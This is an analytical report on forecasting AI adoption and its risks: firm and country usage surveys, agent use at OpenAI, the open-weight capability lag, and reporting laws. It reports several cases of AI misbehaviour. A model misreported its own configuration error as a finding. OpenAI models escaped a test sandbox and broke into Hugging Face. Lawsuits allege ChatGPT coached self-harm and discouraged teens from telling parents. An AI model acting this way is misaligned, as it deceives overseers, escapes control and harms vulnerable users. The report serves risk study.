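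The leading countries may provide an earlier test of the ceiling. Singapore gained 0.9 points in the second quarter and Norway 0.8, about half their previous pace, while the Emirates gained 3.2. One slow quarter doesn't establish a ceiling, and use could still grow as students enter the workforce. OECD (2026) surveys found that three-quarters of students used generative AI, compared with 41 percent of employed people. But if Norway levels off near 50 percent even though almost everyone there is online, internet access was the wrong ceiling to use, and forecasters will need to find out why half of working-age Norwegians don't use AI.

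## What do the heaviest business users of AI show about later deployment?

The heaviest business users show which tasks other firms could already hand to AI, but they are a poor guide to when those firms will do it. The typical researcher at OpenAI uses thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day, while about four in five American firms report using none. Other firms may catch up quickly because they will start with better and cheaper tools. But most of the heavy use so far is in software and AI research, where results are unusually easy to check.

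### How many firms use AI?

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1 percent in 2023. The American survey also includes smaller firms, which use AI less, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

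The next table shows how much AI use varies with firm size. The American figures are from the Census Bureau, as reported by Your AI Reference (2026), and the German figures are from *Legal units using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*, published by Destatis, the national statistics office.

| Size of firm | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| United States, up to 4 employees, early 2026 | under 20% |
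| United States, 100–249 employees, early 2026 | 32% |
| United States, 250 or more employees, early 2026 | 37% |
| Germany, 10–49 employees, 2024 | 17% |
| Germany, 50–249 employees, 2024 | 28% |
| Germany, 250 or more employees, 2024 | 48% |

Industries differ about as much. In the United States, the share was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance. Wholesalers were below the national average. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share of firms using AI in European countries ranges from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. Finland was second at 37.8 percent, but outside the top 25 in Microsoft's ranking of countries by how many people use AI.

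Surveys of the same country can produce different figures because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. In a survey of workers described in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. If both surveys were accurate and covered the same workforce, at least 9 percent of workers were using AI in firms that reported none, some of them probably without telling their employers.

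Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes work such as marketing and bookkeeping. A forecaster who joined the two series and fitted an S-curve to them would mistake part of the rise caused by the new wording for faster adoption.

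A firm that uses AI may use very little of it. Of the American firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. These surveys count an office with one chatbot subscription the same as a company that uses AI throughout its business.

### How OpenAI uses its own agents

OpenAI's researchers delegate work to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing a program, running it and fixing the errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the agents finished these tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main results.

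| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over these months, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models.

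In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about ten times what a typical full-time American worker earns in a day. In mid-August, OpenAI had put the figure at just over $600. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, because list prices include a profit margin. In August the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, over eleven times the median. Researchers' use was also growing faster than that of other teams at the company.

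Spending shows how much AI the researchers use, but not how much they gain from it. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment. Evidence from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is somewhat firmer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's finding did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

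Both companies build the tools they use. GitHub offers a case from outside the two, though it is hardly a typical firm either, since it also sells AI programming tools. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. He estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and he put the AI bill at about $120,000. That comes to about $1,600 per working day, not far below the OpenAI median.

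### Do these firms preview the wider economy?

The argument that the heaviest business users of AI show how other firms will later deploy it has four premises: the other firms do similar work, AI will become cheap enough for them, they can adopt the same ways of working, and they can check the results.

#### Similar tasks

Most jobs contain some tasks that resemble those at OpenAI and many that don't. The management professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he also pointed out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A nurse or an electrician might use AI for paperwork but little else.

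The Remote Labor Index provides the best evidence on computer work outside software. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design. An AI's score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 when it announced that model. AI has therefore also improved at kinds of work that AI developers don't do themselves.

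Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most work because the client has already written down what they want. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on this index and two similar tests would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on less tidy work by giving them tasks from its own office and grading the results as it would an employee's work. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment, such as designing a chart in Epoch's style. In the November round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*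 (Hong, 2026), the best average rose to 82 percent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

That last result understates what AI can do, because Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial. A model could usually do that task acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate it. Tests that exclude tasks AI can already do will keep showing failures even as AI improves.

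#### Falling costs

Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 below its predecessor and made it up to 30 percent faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, so a firm with ordinary needs can do without the strongest model. Yet the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI quadrupled in about two months. Researchers evidently give better agents more work, so other firms may be able to copy, at a modest cost, what OpenAI did last year while falling further behind what it does now.

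The best models may never be worth their price for some work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become even more uneven across the economy. If they are right, OpenAI's depth of use is a poor estimate of where a typical firm's use will level off.

#### Transferable ways of working

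An OpenAI team spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. According to a summary on the programmers' site daily.dev, agents produced about a million lines, while the engineers designed the agents' environment and set up feedback for them. The team started with an empty code repository, but an insurer with forty-year-old software and several thousand employees has to change far more, much as factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors. European firms cited a lack of skills most often as a barrier to AI, at 70.3 percent.

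GitHub's rewrite is counterevidence, because it replaced a large existing system. AI can also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when their infrastructure failed, but they now ask so much less often that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. A firm without infrastructure experts might benefit even more from an agent that can troubleshoot, provided someone there can tell when the agent is wrong.

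#### Results that can be checked

An agent that succeeds half the time can still save money if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a firm lets AI try a task first, checks the result, and gives the task to a person if the AI has failed. This is cheaper than starting with a person when

p × H > A + C

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds, H is the cost of having a person do the task, A is the cost of the AI's attempt and C is the cost of checking it. If a designer charges $600, an attempt costs $20 and a check costs $60, AI is worth trying once it succeeds more than about 13 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent was well below that level in October 2025 and is well above it now. But if checking takes half as long as doing the work and costs $300, the AI must succeed more than 53 percent of the time.

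Programmers can run automatic tests on new code, whereas a lawyer may have to read every case an AI has cited. AI use could therefore rise suddenly in one occupation and hardly at all in another, even if AI improved equally in both.

The formula also holds only if the check catches every failure. In the Epoch trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's researchers noticed the mistake, but a firm that bought the analysis because none of its staff could do it might not have.

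Even in AI research, the leading firms cannot yet hand all of the work to AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a new training technique and compared the results with one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of the human technique's gains. An AI developer's heavy spending therefore does not show that AI can do all of the developer's work.

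### A product that changes while it spreads

Later adopters of most technologies get an improved version, but AI has improved unusually fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial was small and used a single task, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the Fable 5 group was simply more skilled.

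Judging by the Remote Labor Index, a firm that started using AI agents for freelance-style projects in October 2025 would have succeeded at about one in forty of them. A firm starting now would succeed at about two in five on its first day, even if it had learned nothing from the earlier firm's year of effort. A forecast that assumes later firms follow the leader's curve after a fixed delay would therefore badly underestimate what the second firm can do.

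Mobile phone growth in poor countries also depended more on the calendar year than on how long a country had had a network. If AI follows that pattern, forecasters should relate how heavily a firm uses AI first to the tools on sale at the time, and then to the firm's years of experience. Consistent with this, OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, although the company had been building AI for a decade.

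Rapid improvement also gives firms a reason to wait. A company that spends a year designing procedures around one model's weaknesses may find that the next model doesn't have them. Official surveys count a firm that tried a chatbot in 2023 and a firm that runs dozens of agents in 2026 as users of the same technology, so an adoption curve can look smooth even though the product has changed.

### Will other firms follow quickly?

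The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve within months, but people and organisations still have to learn to use the products, reorganise and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

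"AI as Normal Technology" expects adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. For example, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed to work well in development but missed two-thirds of cases in practice and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The paper also cites a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use at work accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

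People who expect fast adoption can point to the poor record of cautious forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was also too cautious.

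However, these forecasts were about different things. The table adds two predictions that American firms made about themselves, the first from the Federal Reserve and the second from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

| Forecast | What it measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | Capability | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | Spending | About $100 billion by July 2026 |
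| About 9% of US firms using AI by mid-2025 (firms' plans) | Adoption share | About 9% |
| 22% of US firms using AI by mid-2026 (firms' plans) | Adoption share | About 20% in spring 2026 |

Forecasters greatly underestimated capability and somewhat underestimated spending, while firms slightly overestimated their own adoption in the latest case. The firms had a somewhat easier task, because they were looking only six months ahead and knew their own plans. Still, raising every AI forecast by the error in the mathematics forecast would have produced far too high an estimate of the number of firms using AI.

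Spending is also a weak guide to how widely firms use AI, because a few heavy users can account for much of it. A hundred thousand people each using $2,400 of AI a day would spend about $55 billion over a working year, more than half the combined revenue in the table. That number of people is equal to less than 0.1% of the United States workforce, which exceeds 150 million.

Todd's evidence therefore does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that capability would grow slowly. OpenAI's researchers and GitHub's engineers changed how they work within months, which is a greater challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Both groups were expert users with money to spend, so their speed is closer to an upper limit for other firms than to a forecast. Among American firms with fewer than 20 employees, AI use did not change meaningfully between December 2025 and May 2026, even though the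 models improved a great deal in that time.

Figures on how deeply firms use AI would help settle the dispute more than new test scores or the share of firms that use AI at all. Last winter, 43 percent of the American firms that had adopted AI used it in more than three business functions. If that share has barely changed in two years, despite much better models, the case for slow diffusion will be considerably stronger. A rapid rise, especially outside software and finance, would suggest that firms can reorganise around AI much faster than they did around electric motors.

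## Can early adopters reveal the risks of wider AI deployment?

Early users can show which everyday harms AI causes and roughly how common they are, but they are a much weaker guide to disasters. A disaster may be too rare to occur among the first million users, may need only one malicious person, or may start inside the company that built the model before anyone else can use it.

### Which harms grow with adoption?

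Some harms, such as wrong medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot, happen to some small fraction of users. Their yearly total is

harms = users × uses per user × chance of harm per use

An adoption curve forecasts only the number of users. On the curves fitted earlier, the share of people using AI grows by a little under 50% by mid-2028, and these harms would grow in proportion if nothing else changed. But people tend to use ChatGPT more often the longer they have it, which would increase the total harm, while better models could make each use safer.

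Serious cyber or biological misuse depends on whether anyone who wants to do great harm can get a capable enough model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks within a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The banks could not have anticipated these attacks from even an accurate forecast of how many Koreans would use AI that autumn.

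Other harms may begin inside the company developing a model. According to OpenAI, its models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said much of the activity came from a research model that only it used, so there were no outside adopters whose experience could have revealed the risk.

### How much does a clean record prove?

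Suppose a million people use an AI product for a year and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. If each user's yearly chance of harm is p, and harms to different users are independent, the chance that no one is harmed is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That chance stays above 5 percent as long as p is below about 3 in a million, so the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3 in a million. In general, n user-years without a case give a bound of about 3/n.

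A rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 cases a year among a billion users. Lowering the bound to 3 cases a year for the same number of users would take a billion user-years without a case, and by then the product would already be in very wide use. The bound also assumes that someone would notice every case. If people notice only one in ten, the original bound rises from 3,000 to 30,000 cases a year.

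For a disaster, what matters is the chance of even one. With N users, that is

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table assumes that each user has a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster in a given year.

| Users | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% |

A safe first year among early adopters is weak evidence that wider deployment will be safe. Someone who starts out thinking the annual risk per user is equally likely to be zero or one in ten million should still give the higher figure a 47.5 percent chance after a safe year with a million users. After a safe year with ten million users, that chance should be 27 percent.

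Real users' risks are not independent, because millions of people share the same model. A faulty update can hurt many of them at once, and a trick that gets past the safeguards works for everyone who learns it. At the same average rate, harms that come in clusters leave more years without any, so a year without harm is even weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and a good record with one model may not carry over to the next.

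### Learning from near misses

Developers can learn more from a small test if they measure how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer. A model's answers vary at random, so a request that the model refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of different requests grows.

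In their method, p is now the highest elicitation probability to expect among a given number of requests, and the logarithm of 1/p shrinks by the same proportion each time that number increases tenfold. In an invented example, if p is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 100,000 among 1,000, the logarithm has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, or by a sixth. Two more reductions of a sixth give a p of about 1 in 3,000 among 100,000 requests, and another two give about 1 in 260 among 10 million. A tester who had never seen a harmful answer could therefore predict that one was likely after release.

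Jones and colleagues tested this on AI-written requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but it still distinguishes a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. Across their tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model too soon.

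The largest of these tests extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand, whereas models in wide use receive billions of requests a day. The method also assumes that later requests will resemble the tested ones, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it. Their method can correct for having too few early users, but not for differences between how early and later users behave.

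### Are early users safer than later ones?

Some early users are probably safer than average. Large firms have adopted AI sooner than small ones, and they are more likely to have security staff and lawyers. A programmer is often better able to spot a wrong answer than a patient asking about a new symptom. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, notes that poorer countries have less money to retrain workers who lose their jobs, and typically fewer checks on a government that uses AI for surveillance or disinformation. The same use of AI could therefore do more damage there than in the countries that adopted first.

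Early users can also be less safe. They get the first versions of a product, before its makers have fixed the worst faults, and they try uses that nobody has written rules for.

The resulting error can be large in either direction. Suppose that the first 10 million users suffer one serious harm per million people a year. Extending that rate to 100 million users gives a forecast of 100 cases a year. The actual number would be 460 if the 90 million newcomers are five times as vulnerable, or 20 if they are equally vulnerable and repairs cut everyone's risk by four-fifths.

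Early evidence can miss the kinds of users described in recent lawsuits. In October 2026 at least eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

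If the allegations are true, the experience of professional users would have given little warning of these harms. An engineer who uses ChatGPT to check a program learns nothing about how it talks to a lonely fifteen-year-old. But students use AI more than workers do, so young people, including some of the most vulnerable users, were early adopters who are counted with everyone else in national adoption shares. A forecaster would learn more by comparing harm across types of users than between early and late adopters.

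The lawsuits are also better evidence about earlier versions of ChatGPT than about the current one. All the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

Legal evidence arrives slowly, too. The states sued almost four years after ChatGPT launched. By then, many people in developing countries had already started using chatbots, so the evidence came too late to warn them. Social media took longer. In August 2026, almost sixteen years after Instagram launched, Meta agreed to its $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers.

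Incident databases are faster, but their counts are hard to turn into rates. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of harm mostly from the news. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, so reported incidents per ChatGPT user fell. This is more likely because journalists report the first case of a new kind of harm and ignore later ones than because AI became much safer. The database is good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, but its totals are a poor measure of how often it does.

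### How long do dangerous abilities take to spread?

The most useful forecast for misuse is when a dangerous ability will spread from a few companies to anyone who wants it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that a model of a given quality costs less to train each year, so more people can afford one. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead. These spenders usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others gain them later.

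The leading developers can use that interval for defence, for example by using their models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had designed. Some dangerous biological abilities may also not appear first in the most expensive models. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

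Falling costs alone would take years to spread an AI ability widely. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both rates held for language models, training costs would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that cost $100 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, would cost $1 million after a little over three and a half years.

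The actual delay is months, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Developers can also learn from each other's models without permission. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce the models' abilities.

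*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the lag between frontier and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders. That time ends permanently when a developer publishes the weights of a model that has caught up, because nobody can then recall the copies, monitor their use or ban a user.

Several groups have measured this delay by finding the first closed model to perform as well as a given open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covered its successor, GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability to compare the leading open-weight models from China and the United States in December.

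| Open-weight model | Type of test | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking, UK government | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking, US government | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | General ability, US government | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability, combined index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
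| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | General ability, combined index | about 6 months |

The delay in hacking ability seems to have shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. It isn't clear whether open-weight models are closer to the leaders in hacking than in general ability. The American tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that they are, but Epoch AI, which also publishes Barry's estimate, found an average delay of only four months in general ability, which suggests the opposite. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a delay of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. A forecaster should therefore not assume the same delay for every dangerous ability.

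Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, more time passes between discovery and open release than the table shows, but only those companies can use the extra time.

### Did the delay predict the next dangerous model?

In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Adding the four-to-seven-month delay that AISI had measured for open-weight models would predict an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI cautioned, however, that the delay could not show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

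An open-weight model seems to have matched Mythos Preview on schedule, at least in one skill. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag, published in October, can be consistent with this because it combines many hacking tests, and a model can catch up on one skill before it catches up on average. Defenders need to plan for the date when a model first catches up on one skill, because an attacker may need only that one.

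Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Those controls may not last, since the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The simulated networks lacked active defenders, so the results probably overstate what these models could do against a well-protected company.

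Attackers can therefore adopt faster than defenders. One criminal can download a model on the day of its release, whereas an effective defence requires thousands of firms to update their software and change how they work. An interval of four to seven months may be long enough for a large bank to do this, but probably not for a small supplier with access to the bank's systems.

### Chinese models inside American companies

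Open-weight models also spread through ordinary business. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies, from startups to some of the largest, increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The main examples in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

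The committees treat these companies as early adopters whose choice others will copy, as happened with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a reasonable basis for predicting adoption, since low prices attract buyers in both cases, but a weaker one for predicting harm. Using a Chinese model for customer service does not in itself injure anyone, and the committees have a political interest in limiting Chinese technology.

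The most useful finding for forecasters is that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that it sells to other companies, which may not know where the model came from. Surveys of AI adoption would count all these companies simply as AI users, or miss them. If the original model had a hidden flaw, nobody would have a list of the products that shared it.

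### What will the new reporting laws reveal?

Three American states now have laws that should reveal some incidents sooner than lawsuits do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computing-intensive models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours starting in January 2027, and a similar Illinois law takes effect that same month. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

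These laws should help most with harms that begin inside a developer, which adoption data don't cover. California also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. But its definition of a critical incident is narrow. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified. The definition mostly excludes bad medical advice and emotional dependence, the harms that grow most predictably with adoption.

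The laws also apply mainly to large developers. New York's covers those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it leaves out a small firm that adapts an open-weight model. No reporting law will make criminals disclose what they do with a downloaded model on a private computer. The reports will therefore mostly describe models whose makers can already see how people use them. If people with harmful aims move from ChatGPT to downloaded models, reported incidents could fall while attacks rise.
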